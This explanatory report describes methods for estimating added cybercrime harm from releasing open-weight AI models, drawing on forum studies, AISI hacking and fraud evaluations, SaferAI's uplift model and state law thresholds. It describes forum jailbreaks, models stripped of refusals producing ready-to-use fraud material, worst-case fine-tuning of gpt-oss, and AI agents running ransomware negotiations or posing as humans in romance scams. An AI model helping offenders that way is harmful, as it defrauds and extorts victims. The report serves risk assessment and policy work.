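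*What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) examines which models offenders discuss. The researchers used a security company's search tool to find 12,707 threads from January to July 2025, and kept 163 from 21 forums, some of them invitation-only. Legal AI products were discussed in 61 of the threads they kept. ChatGPT came up in 32 of those 61, DeepSeek in 17, Claude in 12, Llama in 6 and Mistral in 5. DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral, whose developers have released many open-weight models, make up 28 of the 98 mentions of the ten most common tools, or about 29%.

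That figure is weak evidence of how offenders divide between open and closed models, but there is little other evidence. A mention can be a question or a complaint, and someone who mentions DeepSeek may be using the company's own app rather than running the open model themselves. The sample included only threads about malicious uses of AI, so it also can't show how many offenders use no AI. Dupont and colleagues warn that undercover security analysts may have written some of the posts, and that offenders may keep their most valuable knowledge to themselves.

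*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) is the largest study and draws on an archive of over 100 million posts. The researchers found 97,895 AI-related threads from November 2022 to December 2025, read about 3,200 of them closely, and then added a smaller sample running to July 2026. Offenders mostly used AI for ordinary programming, mass-produced web content, social media bots and romance scams. It helped beginners little with hacking, because they couldn't spot the mistakes in the code it wrote and ready-made scripts were easier to use. The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* reports the experts' view that most cybercriminals lack the skills or resources for real innovation.

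From January 2026, Hughes and colleagues saw forum members take up Claude for programming on a large scale, much as legitimate software companies were doing. But newcomers kept complaining that they couldn't get anything useful out of it.

The number of forum posts about AI is a poor guide to how many offenders use it. Threads about generating articles automatically peaked early and then declined steadily. The researchers think this may be because people stopped asking once the methods worked. Fewer posts could therefore mean that more offenders use AI.

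The study also offers some evidence about r. Many of the schemes that use AI earn little, in some cases a few hundred dollars a week. If the people running them were typical users, r would be below 1 and the share of losses would be smaller than the share of offenders. But the study covers only forums that are open to anyone, so it misses closed groups and the largest criminal organisations, and its authors suspect that more professional operations commit most AI-assisted fraud against companies. Forum studies are therefore probably least informative about the large frauds that dominate reported losses, which have the greatest effect on s.

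Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI were transforming crime elsewhere, AI-based tools and services would have turned up for sale on the forums. This is reasonable for independent developers, who need customers, but a fraud operation with its own programmers would have no reason to sell its tools.

### Reported cases and complaints

Security companies do see some of the more professional attacks. Axios describes three cases from 2026. In one, a single hacker used AI agents for most of a ransomware attack, including the negotiation with the victim. In another, a lone attacker used AI to finish weeks of work in 72 hours. The third was a bank fraud scheme in Mexico that relied partly on malware written by AI. Researchers told Axios that criminals were moving from experiments to real use.

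These reports count incidents that a company investigated and chose to publish. They don't give the number of investigated attacks in which no AI was found, so they can't be used to calculate the share of attacks that involved AI. They may overrepresent AI because the companies sell protection, and a new kind of attack makes better publicity than an ordinary one. They may also miss some AI use, because investigators sometimes recognise it from mistakes, such as prompts left in the malware, that a careful offender may avoid. In the ransomware case, an outside analyst suspected that the AI had made up the bitcoin address for the payment, which would have made it impossible for the attacker to collect a ransom.

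Attempts to derive a percentage from this kind of material have produced unreliable figures. Dupont and colleagues recall that a 2025 report from MIT's Sloan School of Management claimed AI was behind 80% of ransomware, a figure security professionals quickly debunked.

AI developers' own reports of misuse are biased towards closed models, because developers can examine how customers use those models but can't do the same for open-weight ones. In 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its tools for espionage. Espionage of this kind also contributes little to the loss figures in L.

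Complaints to the FBI are the only evidence measured in money. According to Sundriyal and colleagues, the bureau logged over 22,000 complaints involving AI in 2025. These made up about 2.2% of all complaints but about 4% of losses, so the average loss was roughly $40,000, about twice the overall average. This suggests that r is above 1, contrary to the impression from the forums. However, victims may be more likely to notice AI in elaborate scams that take a lot of money. The figures also don't separate open models from closed ones.

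Reports of growing use are consistent with the evidence that most offenders lack skill. When the open-weight model GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, members of Russian-language forums were soon discussing how easily they could get it to help with hacking, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. A consultant who had seen these discussions said offenders' skill had not caught up with their desire to use AI at scale. Some offenders are skilled, though. Dupont and colleagues rated 40% of the conversations they studied as showing no technical knowledge beyond ordinary chatbot use, but 32% as showing real expertise.

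If an offender runs the model but lacks the skill to gain anything from it, an analyst can either count him as a user with zero uplift or leave him out of s. Leaving him out and also lowering u because many offenders are unskilled would count the same lack of skill twice.

### How far open models trail closed ones

An offender has less reason to use an open model if a much better closed one is available. In July 2026, AISI compared two leading open models with earlier closed ones on 70 short hacking tasks. The easiest could be done by a technically minded beginner, and the hardest need ten years' experience. AISI also calculated the cost per task, counting only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

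| Open model | Closed model of similar ability | Gap between releases | Cost per task, open model | Cost per task, closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | $6.12 | $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | $0.28 | $12.50 |

On long attacks against simulated networks, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The costs are based on the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models through other providers, so its own costs may have differed.

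The newest comparison is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December. Mythos 5, a closed model, came out in June. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro four months later, in October, and its weights five months later, in November. AISI concluded that this gap had "broadly held".

*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi completed the attack on a small simulated company network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 never. With so few attempts, these differences could easily be due to chance. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network, though two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had. Each successful attack by Kimi cost about $42. The networks had stronger security than those in earlier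 tests but still no human defenders.

### What decides which model an offender uses

For most fraud, it hardly matters whether a model is a few months behind the strongest one. A model from 2025 can write a persuasive message in good Spanish, and a higher score at hacking won't make the message more persuasive. Since most reported losses come from online fraud, many offenders have little reason to look for the strongest model. A model's ability matters more to offenders who break into networks.

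A closed model is often good enough for criminals because much of what they ask for looks innocent, such as fixing a website or sorting a list of contacts. For requests that closed models refuse, forum members share "jailbreaks", ways to get a model to ignore its safety training. Hughes and colleagues found that since late 2024 these have usually worked for only a few days or a week. Discussion then moved towards jailbreaks for open models, which keep working because the developer can't update a copy that someone has already downloaded. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks, so it needed no jailbreak for them.

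Offenders on the forums that Dupont and colleagues studied valued open models mainly for their lack of restrictions and their privacy, and less for their low cost. Criminals can also get access to closed models cheaply. One seller offered accounts with a $250-a-month Google AI subscription for $80 each.

Hardware keeps most people from running the largest open models themselves. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro in the 3-trillion-parameter class. Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights fill 1.5 terabytes, and a high-end gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory can hold less than 2% of that. Smaller models fit on such a card, but forum members complain that they are slow and much less capable. An offender can rent access to a large model that someone else hosts, but the host may be able to see what he does and close his account, so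 he loses much of the privacy that made an open model attractive.

An analyst at the security company Expel told Axios that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT, because open models take more expertise and computing power.

This could change if closed models become harder to get or refuse more requests, which would make open models more attractive, especially to offenders who can afford the hardware. Access can end suddenly, as it did in June 2026 when an American licence requirement led Anthropic to switch off two models. In December the company said it would block all customers from using Claude for work on breaking encryption.

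### Why the strongest open model may not be the most popular

Offenders who want an open model may not choose the strongest one. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, scored 50.5 on a test of exploiting known software flaws, against 42.2 for OpenAI's gpt-oss and 26.7 for DeepSeek R1. A month after its release, it had only 10% as many downloads as R1 and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss had at the same age. Download counts leave out people who use a hosted copy, and gpt-oss beat Kimi on another hacking test. Still, the figures show that a capable new model can attract few users.

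Price is another reason. In AISI's July comparison, the long simulated attack cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $46 with GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 was better at hacking, but someone who mainly wants thousands of messages would probably choose the cheaper model.

The strongest model also changes quickly. GLM-5.2 was the most capable open model at hacking in June 2026. By late July, UK AISI and CAISI had found Kimi K3 ahead of it. On a test of writing working attacks on browser software, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3.1 Pro reached a new level later in the year. An offender who has built his routine around one model may not want to switch every few months. A release can also keep gaining users after it loses the lead, so an analyst estimating a release's harm should follow that model for the whole year.

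Some offenders pay for a criminal chatbot whose operator chooses the underlying model. Hughes and colleagues quote a post in which people who appear to be the developers of one such service admit that it ran on GPT-J 6B, a small open model that was already years old. An analyst should count the customers of such a service as users of the underlying model, since their crimes contribute to the same losses.

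### Low, middle and high values

The theory of how innovations spread, which Dupont and colleagues apply to cybercrime, divides a population into innovators (the first 2.5%), early adopters (the next 13.5%) and an early majority (another 34%), for running totals of 2.5%, 16% and 50%. These are conventional shares of people, and they don't measure how far a particular model has spread or how much damage its users do.

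It is more useful to split s into three parts that the evidence can at least partly address:

s = (share of losses from offenders who use AI) × (part of those losses from users of open models) × (part of those from users of the strongest open model)

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses from offenders who use AI | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Part from users of open models | 20% | 30% | 50% |
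| Part from users of the strongest open model | 25% | 33% | 60% |
| User share (s), rounded | 1% | 5% | 25% |

The low value assumes that AI remains most common in small schemes, as the forum studies suggest, and that most offenders are content with closed models or cheaper open ones. Its 20% for all AI use is still almost five times the share of losses that comes from complaints mentioning AI, which allows for AI use that victims don't notice.

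In the middle case, offenders who use AI cause half of all losses, which seems plausible now that AI tools are routine on the forums. The 30% for open models comes from their share of mentions in 2025. Those mentions probably overstate how many offenders actually ran an open model, but open models have become more capable since then. The 33% for the strongest model is mostly a judgement based on the cheaper alternatives and the rapid turnover.

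The high value of s would require large fraud operations and ransomware gangs to adopt the model. They can afford the servers and have the most to gain from avoiding a provider that monitors its customers. A few of them could raise s a great deal without changing the share of offenders much. A value well above 25% would require many of the biggest operations to settle on the same open model within a year, and none of the evidence so far points to that.

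These values are for cybercrime as a whole. If L covers only break-ins and ransomware, a value between 5% and 25% is easier to defend, because a model's ability matters more for those crimes and closed models are more likely to refuse to help with them. If L covers only fraud against individuals, the analyst should stay between 1% and 5% unless there is evidence that large scam operations have adopted the model.

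## How much the model adds for those who use it

The uplift, u, that a model gives its users depends on both the model and their next best alternative. That alternative could be an older open model, a closed model, ordinary software or a hired accomplice.

### What the offender would use instead

The choice of comparison can change u more than the model's abilities do. Suppose a gang would cause these losses in a year with each of four tools (the figures are invented):

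| Tool | Losses in a year | Uplift from the new open model, compared with this tool |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software | $1.00 million | 50% |
| Older open model | $1.30 million | 15% |
| Closed model | $1.45 million | 3% |
| New open model | $1.50 million | – |

The correct row is the one for the tool the gang would use if the developer kept the weights private. For a gang with working accounts on a closed model, u is 3%. If the provider keeps closing those accounts, the gang must use the older open model, and u is 15%.

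Many studies compare a model with no AI at all. If the new model raises harm by a and the older tool raises it by b, both compared with no AI, then:

u = (1 + a) ÷ (1 + b) − 1

Here that is 1.5 ÷ 1.3 − 1, or 15%. Subtracting 30% from 50% would give 20%, which is too high.

Offenders have different alternatives, so u in the formula for added harm is an average weighted by losses. Suppose 60% of the losses caused by the model's users come from gangs that would otherwise use the closed model, 30% from those that would use the older open model and 10% from those that would use ordinary software. The average is then about 11%. Almost half of it comes from the last group, so a few offenders with poor alternatives can raise u considerably.

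In romance-baiting scams, criminals win a victim's affection and then take their money. A model's help with these scams is naturally compared with that of hired workers. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) reports interviews with 145 insiders and five victims, and a seven-day comparison of how well an AI agent and a human operative built trust with people who didn't expect to be talking to a machine. It concludes that current models can pass for human in long, trust-building conversations. Safeguards in commercial models missed this use because friendly and supportive chat is harmless in itself.

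A syndicate that replaces paid staff with such an agent could run many more conversations for the same money, so the uplift compared with paid staff may be large. But if commercial closed models will also hold these conversations, a new open model adds little for a syndicate that already has access to a closed one.

### Splitting a ransomware attack into steps

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, by the research organisation SaferAI, is one of the most detailed attempts to estimate uplift. Its nine scenarios range from an amateur who redirects a company's invoices to espionage by a state. The others are data theft with bought passwords, the sale of stolen access, attacks that overload a website, ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites.

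In each scenario, the yearly harm is the number of offenders times the attempts per offender times the chance of success times the damage per success. The team took the steps of each attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' tactics. It assumed that an attack succeeds only if every step does, so the attack's chance of success is the product of the chances for each step.

The study's worked example is ransomware against small businesses. The offenders are groups of about ten people who rent their ransomware from a larger gang. They break into companies with 75 to 250 employees through unpatched software, steal files and then encrypt them. Without AI, the calculation is:

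10 groups × 200 attempts a year × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The team assumed that there were 700 ransomware affiliates, the people and groups who carry out attacks with rented ransomware, and that about 200 of them were ten-person groups. It assumed that 40% of these groups go after companies of this size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt files, and that 29% of those break in through unpatched software. That leaves about nine groups, which the team rounded to 10, with a range of 1 to 40.

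The figure of 200 attempts a year is a compromise between the roughly 150 that the group's working hours would allow and the 350 that the team's reading of past successes suggests. That reading is questionable because the team's records show roughly three to six successful attacks a year per affiliate, which the team treated as a figure per person and multiplied by ten. At 200 attempts and a 6.4% success rate, each group succeeds about 13 times a year. If the affiliates in the records were often groups, this baseline could be two to four times too high.

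The 6.4% is the product of the chances of success at nine steps, which range from 50% (running malicious code on the victim's machines) to 90% (collecting the files, and staying in contact with the malware). The damage per successful attack is $815,000, which the team rounded down. The victim's recovery cost is $650,000 of this, and the other $165,000 is the ransom averaged over all victims, since about 30% pay and the team put the mean payment at $550,000.

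One of the team's two checks concerns the offenders' incomes. The model implies ransoms of $2.1 million a year per group, or $210,000 per member, which leaves each member perhaps $150,000 after the ransomware supplier's share and other costs. That is about five times the $30,000 the team assumed a Russian cybersecurity professional earns, so the crime would be worth committing. One convicted affiliate of the LockBit gang made more, extorting $1.9 million in three years.

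The other check compares ransoms with a worldwide total. The ten groups together have 100 members and collect about $20 million a year, or about $200,000 per member. The team thinks roughly 3,000 people work as affiliates. If they all collected ransoms at that rate, the total would be about $600 million a year. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, counted $813 million in 2024.

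These checks make the income per offender plausible, but they leave much of the $102 million untested. Neither check includes recovery costs, which make up four fifths of that figure. The number of groups, the factor with the widest range, is also missing from both because it cancels out when the team scales up from 100 people to 3,000.

### From benchmark scores to uplift

To estimate what AI adds, SaferAI used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. SaferAI ranked the tasks by difficulty, then asked experts how each factor in the scenario would change if offenders had an AI that could solve tasks up to a given level. For each factor, experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that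 range.

The team invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts gave estimates, discussed them in a workshop and then revised them. This took so much work that it was done only for the small-business ransomware scenario. For all nine scenarios, the team also had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts, such as a malware analyst and a network defender. The team then drew 100,000 random samples from the estimates to get a range for the total.

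The table gives the simulated experts' results for small-business ransomware. The main figures are the most likely values, with 90% ranges in brackets. The best AI of autumn 2025 solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench.

| Factor | Without AI | Best AI of autumn 2025 | AI that solves both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 10 (1–40) | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 (75–500) | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
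| Breaking in | 60% (25–90%) | 66% (18–93%) | 77% (25–92%) |
| Running malicious code | 50% (20–90%) | 61% (10–92%) | 60% (23–90%) |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% (25–90%) | 76% (18–95%) | 82% (26–95%) |
| Spreading through the network | 65% (50–80%) | 70% (45–86%) | 71% (46–89%) |
| Encrypting the files | 80% (60–90%) | 82% (69–93%) | 84% (69–95%) |
| Recovery cost per victim | $650,000 ($0.3–1.5 million) | $703,000 ($0.3–1.8 million) | $761,000 ($0.4–1.5 million) |

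The 2025 AI improves no step's chance of success by more than 11 percentage points, but the gains compound. Multiplying the most likely values for the steps gives an overall chance of success of about 10%, up from 6.4%. Four steps stay at their baseline values in this calculation because the team didn't ask about steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time.

For the whole scenario, the most likely harm is $103 million a year with the 2025 AI, with a 90% range of $8.8 million to $1.75 billion. With an AI that solves both benchmarks, it is $196 million, with a range of $30 million to $2.9 billion. The similarity between the $103 million and the $102 million baseline doesn't show that AI made no difference, because the baseline is a simple product of most likely values, while the $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided simulated distribution. The two simulated figures are easier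 to compare with each other, and the harm appears to be roughly twice as high with the stronger AI as with the 2025 AI.

The 2025 AI raised expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing by amateurs. Expected harm fell in espionage and in ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But the fall is partly an artefact of the method, because the simulated experts also tended to give narrower ranges than those in the baseline, which cut off the most expensive outcomes and lowered the average.

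The human experts expected much more uplift than the simulated ones. The two groups gave similar chances of success for each step, differing by no more than 6% on average. But the simulated estimates for the number of offenders, the number of attempts and the damage were up to 70% lower, and the two groups' estimates of the increase in total harm could differ by more than a factor of ten. It isn't obvious which group is right. One human expert estimated that a factor would be only a third as high with AI as without it, and another gave the same answer for easy and hard tasks.

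The benchmarks are also a poor match for some of the factors. Neither tests the ability to persuade people, although phishing is the scenario with the largest uplift. The team used Cybench for the success of ransom negotiations, mostly because some of its puzzles involve cryptography. The team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions.

Anyone who still wants to use one of these results in the formula for added harm would need to adjust it. SaferAI assumed that every offender in a scenario uses AI and that no safeguard stops them, so the uplift applies only to the users' share of the losses, s. Its baseline is offenders without AI, so the result must be converted with the formula above. The growth in the number of groups also includes newcomers, so adding new-entrant harm, E, would count them twice. Some of the extra groups may have switched from another kind of crime, in which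 case losses from that crime would fall.

### How much a model helps with fraud

Hacking benchmarks have little relevance to online fraud. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues at AISI (2026) tested 14 models on romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of a chief executive. With advice from police and policy experts, they wrote sequences of 12 requests that follow a fraud from planning to finding more victims. They ran 1,674 of these sequences, or 20,088 tests in total.

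Another language model graded each response from 1 to 6, using criteria the researchers had developed with the experts. On the scale for usable material, 88.5% of responses scored 1 or 2, which means a refusal or generic information, and 5.6% scored 4 or more, the level at which a criminal could use the material immediately. Scores for information were a little higher. 67.5% of responses were refusals or no better than a basic web search, and 7.5% gave detailed guidance of the kind usually found only in specialist communities.

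Two of the models, uncensored open-weight versions that no longer refuse requests, produced ready-to-use material in 22.5% of their responses. AISI's own summary, *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, attributes the high-scoring responses "almost entirely" to open-weight models with weakened or removed safeguards. This is hard to reconcile with the paper. The number of sequences implies 31 model set-ups, since the researchers tested some models with several settings. At that rate, the two uncensored models can account for only about a quarter of all the ready-to-use responses. The other set-ups must have produced such material about 4% of the time, so removing the safeguards seems to raise the rate about fivefold.

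The model that helped most was an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a gaming PC. This is probably the most useful result for estimating u. Newer and larger models did not score consistently higher. If a small model from 2024 already gives a fraudster the most usable text, a stronger release adds very little, even if it complies with every request.

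Mai and colleagues relied on experts' judgement of what a person could find with a search engine, rather than measuring it. They tested only text, while much of the reported fraud with AI involves fake images and video. They also graded the quality of advice and drafts, not the labour a model saves by talking to hundreds of victims at once. Their results suggest that u is small for offenders who need advice or a script, but give little guidance about a syndicate that wants to automate its conversations.

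### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Testing an open-weight model in its released form can understate u, because offenders can modify the model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore tried to make OpenAI's gpt-oss as dangerous as they could before its release. They assumed an attacker with expert staff and millions of dollars for computing, and trained versions of the model to comply with harmful requests and to solve hacking challenges.

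The training made little difference to the model's hacking ability. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. On simulated computer networks, every version failed every time unless the researchers gave it hints. Most failures happened because the model managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up on promising approaches too early, and had little to do with security knowledge. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. An attacker might accept that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but on a live system they would probably lead to detection.

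All versions scored at or below OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be well below its threshold for high cyber risk. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights. They also suggest that u was close to zero for an offender who could already use o3. o3 refused only 0.7% of the hacking tasks, so its safeguards would not have driven many such users away. But o3 was the only other model in the hacking tests. The researchers compared gpt-oss with other open models, such as DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2, only in biology, so the hacking results don't show how much gpt-oss would add for an offender who wanted a model he could run privately.

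The reassuring finding that the worst case is harmless soon stopped applying to new open models. gpt-oss failed mainly because it was bad at long tasks in general, and newer open models are much better at them. In 2026, two Kimi models completed attacks on simulated company networks, though not on the ones OpenAI used. The method is still useful for assessing a new release.

### Steps that the model does not speed up

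A model can be excellent at one part of a crime and still add little, because the offender has to do the other parts as well. Suppose a gang spends a share a of its working time on tasks that the model makes k times as fast. The number of attacks it can carry out then grows by this factor:

1 ÷ (1 − a + a ÷ k)

If writing and translating messages takes 20% of a gang's time and the model makes it ten times as fast, the gang can carry out 22% more attacks. Even if the model did this work instantly, the increase would be only 25%, because the gang would still need as much time for other tasks, such as finding people with money to lose, keeping them talking and moving the proceeds.

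How much each task holds offenders back depends on the crime. In ransomware, laundering is fairly cheap, since services that disguise the origin of cryptocurrency charge 1% to 3%. Victims are also plentiful, since one device in ten may still lack a security fix four months after its release. The SaferAI team thought the most time-consuming work includes choosing companies worth attacking, moving around inside their networks and negotiating the ransom. A model may well help with some of this. In bank fraud, collecting the money is often the harder part, because banks can freeze a transfer however persuasive the scammer's message was.

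SaferAI's simulated experts predicted that attempts per offender would rise only modestly, partly because more attacks attract more police attention and require more infrastructure. This rise was not the main cause of uplift in any of the nine scenarios.

A bottleneck in offenders' income may not limit the harm to victims. In SaferAI's scenario, about 70% of ransomware victims pay no ransom but still face an average recovery cost of $650,000. Difficulty in collecting or laundering ransoms reduces these recovery costs only if it leads some offenders to stop.

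Bottlenecks also mean that the uplift, u, can jump from one model to the next. Murray and colleagues describe work by Rodriguez and colleagues, who used more than 12,000 incidents involving AI to identify representative attacks. They counted a step as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the attacker's resources, and measured how much AI reduced the resources it took. A model that makes an easy step easier barely changes the total resources an attack takes, while one that removes the main bottleneck can change them a great deal. In SaferAI's scenario for large infrastructure sites, the simulated experts thought that the 2025 AI gave no real help with sophisticated break-ins, but that an AI able to solve both benchmarks probably would. An analyst who extrapolated from the earlier model's uplift would miss this increase.

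### Small additions and the case for withholding

Marginal risk is the right measure of what one release changes, but it can make a large increase over many releases look harmless. Suppose developers publish four models a year for three years, and each raises the harm its users cause by 5% compared with the one before. None of the twelve would cross a 10% threshold, but together they would raise the harm by about 80%. The baseline loss would also grow each year, so each new release would still seem to add little by comparison.

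Wallace and colleagues judged the marginal risk of gpt-oss to be small, but warned that a series of open releases could reach a dangerous level without any single large step, so developers should also consider absolute risk. The problem is worst when releases coincide. If two companies publish equally capable models in the same week, each can correctly argue that its model adds nothing because the other is available.

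The opposing argument is that withholding a model achieves little if offenders can soon get something similar. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, puts this into a mathematical model. Each group finds an adequate substitute after a random wait, at a rate of λ per year, so the average wait is 1 ÷ λ years. If the model gives a group a capability worth q, then the expected capability that a release adds after t years, compared with withholding, is:

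q × e^(−λt)

The exponential term is the probability that the group would still have no substitute. In Commey's illustrative baseline, sophisticated attackers wait an average of 1.05 years for a substitute and ordinary defenders wait 1.43 years. If the model is equally useful to both, after one year a release adds 39% of its full value for the attackers and 50% for the defenders, so withholding it would delay the defenders more.

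Opportunistic attackers are the exception because they don't steal weights or build their own models. Commey therefore sets their rate close to zero, so a release gives them nearly the full uplift. This assumption is reasonable if all developers withhold, but too pessimistic if only one does. In 2026 a rival overtook the strongest open model within weeks. Suppose a comparable open model would appear after six months on average, so that λ is 2. The release then adds an average of 43% of its full value over the year, falling to 14% by the end. A yearly estimate uses the average, so a model with an initial uplift of 20% would have a u of about 9%.

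Commey's model doesn't show that release is generally better. He compared four policies over 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Release with safeguards gave the best result in 43.6% of cases, early access for selected defenders followed by release in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3%, and release with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on which assumptions he allowed. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of cases with a narrower set of values and in 32.3% with a wider set.

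The amount of opportunistic misuse had a particularly strong effect on whether controlled access was best. It was the best option in 2.5% of the cases with the least misuse and in 38.2% of those with the most. Anyone arguing that withholding the model is pointless therefore still needs to estimate how much harm opportunistic offenders would do with it.

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because one is about a single release and the other is about all releases. An analyst can calculate u twice, first against the best tools available on the day of release and then against the best tools available on a fixed earlier date, such as the start of the previous year. The first figure helps a developer who can't influence what others publish. The second is more useful to a government, which can set rules for all developers.

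### Plausible values for u

For text-based fraud, a u of 0% to 5% for a single release seems reasonable, since small and old models can already do most of what a fraudster needs. u could be higher for a model that is much better at imitating voices or running many conversations cheaply.

For break-ins and ransomware, SaferAI's simulated experts expected harm to roughly double between the best AI of 2025 and one that solves both benchmarks. If that increase is spread over four or five releases, each adds about 15% to 20%. The human experts' estimates would justify a higher figure, and a release that removed a major bottleneck by itself could have a u of 100% or more. A rival release soon afterwards, or easy access to an equally good closed model, would lower u.

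## Comparing the result with a harm threshold

Suppose an analyst chooses values for L, s and u and calculates that a release would add $2 billion a year to cybercrime losses. Whether that is too much depends on the harm threshold, T. T is a decision about how much harm to accept, so better data can't settle it. Lawmakers and AI companies have published several thresholds, but hardly any are stated as an amount of money per year, as the estimate is.

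### State laws and the $1 billion figure

California passed the first American law on the safety of the most powerful AI models, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the governor signed it on 29 September 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law concerns "catastrophic risk". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text, which defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

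- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or a crime such as extortion or theft, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025. That version set the threshold at 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). That threshold is now out of date because the governor signed an amendment on 27 March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses California's definition and specifies that a loss in the value of shares is not property damage, so an analyst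 can't count the fall in a hacked company's stock price. Illinois has since passed a third law with a virtually identical definition. It takes effect on the same day as New York's, but developers need not publish a safety framework there until 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The $1 billion figure in these laws determines which risks a developer has to address. None of the laws forbids releasing a model that could cause that much damage. Under SB 53, a company with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations must publish a framework describing how it sets thresholds, applies safeguards and decides on release. The company chooses the thresholds itself. Models trained with less computing power fall outside the law, although the legislature conceded in its findings that models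 behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. That could matter for open-weight models, which usually trail the best closed ones.

An older figure, $500 million, comes from SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an early draft covered models that could enable at least that much damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

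### What companies use

Most companies define their thresholds by what a model can do. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, explains that abilities are easier to measure than risk. It finds that the Forum's members broadly agree on two warning signs: a model that significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and a model that can carry out a whole attack by itself. Neither can serve as T without an estimate of the damage the ability would cause.

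*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), written for the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, compares the main developers' policies and finds few numbers in them. xAI defines catastrophic misuse as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but it had no threshold specific to hacking and relied on training its models to refuse. Refusal training would do little for an open-weight model, since offenders can remove the refusals. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

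| Threshold | Amount | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | A single incident |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | $500 million | Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or crimes a model commits autonomously |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths, or $1 billion | Weapons of mass destruction, or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure |
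| OpenAI | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Severe harm in general |
| Google DeepMind | None ("severe scale") | Additional expected harm from high-impact cyberattacks |
| Meta | None ("widespread economic damage") | Automated scams against people or companies |
| Magic | None (a tenfold cut in attackers' costs) | Finding unknown software flaws, or breaking critical infrastructure |

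This vagueness is typical of AI companies' safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, often because its policy used words such as "severe" without any measurable condition. An analyst who wants to apply one of these policies therefore has to choose a numerical threshold.

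### One large incident or many small ones

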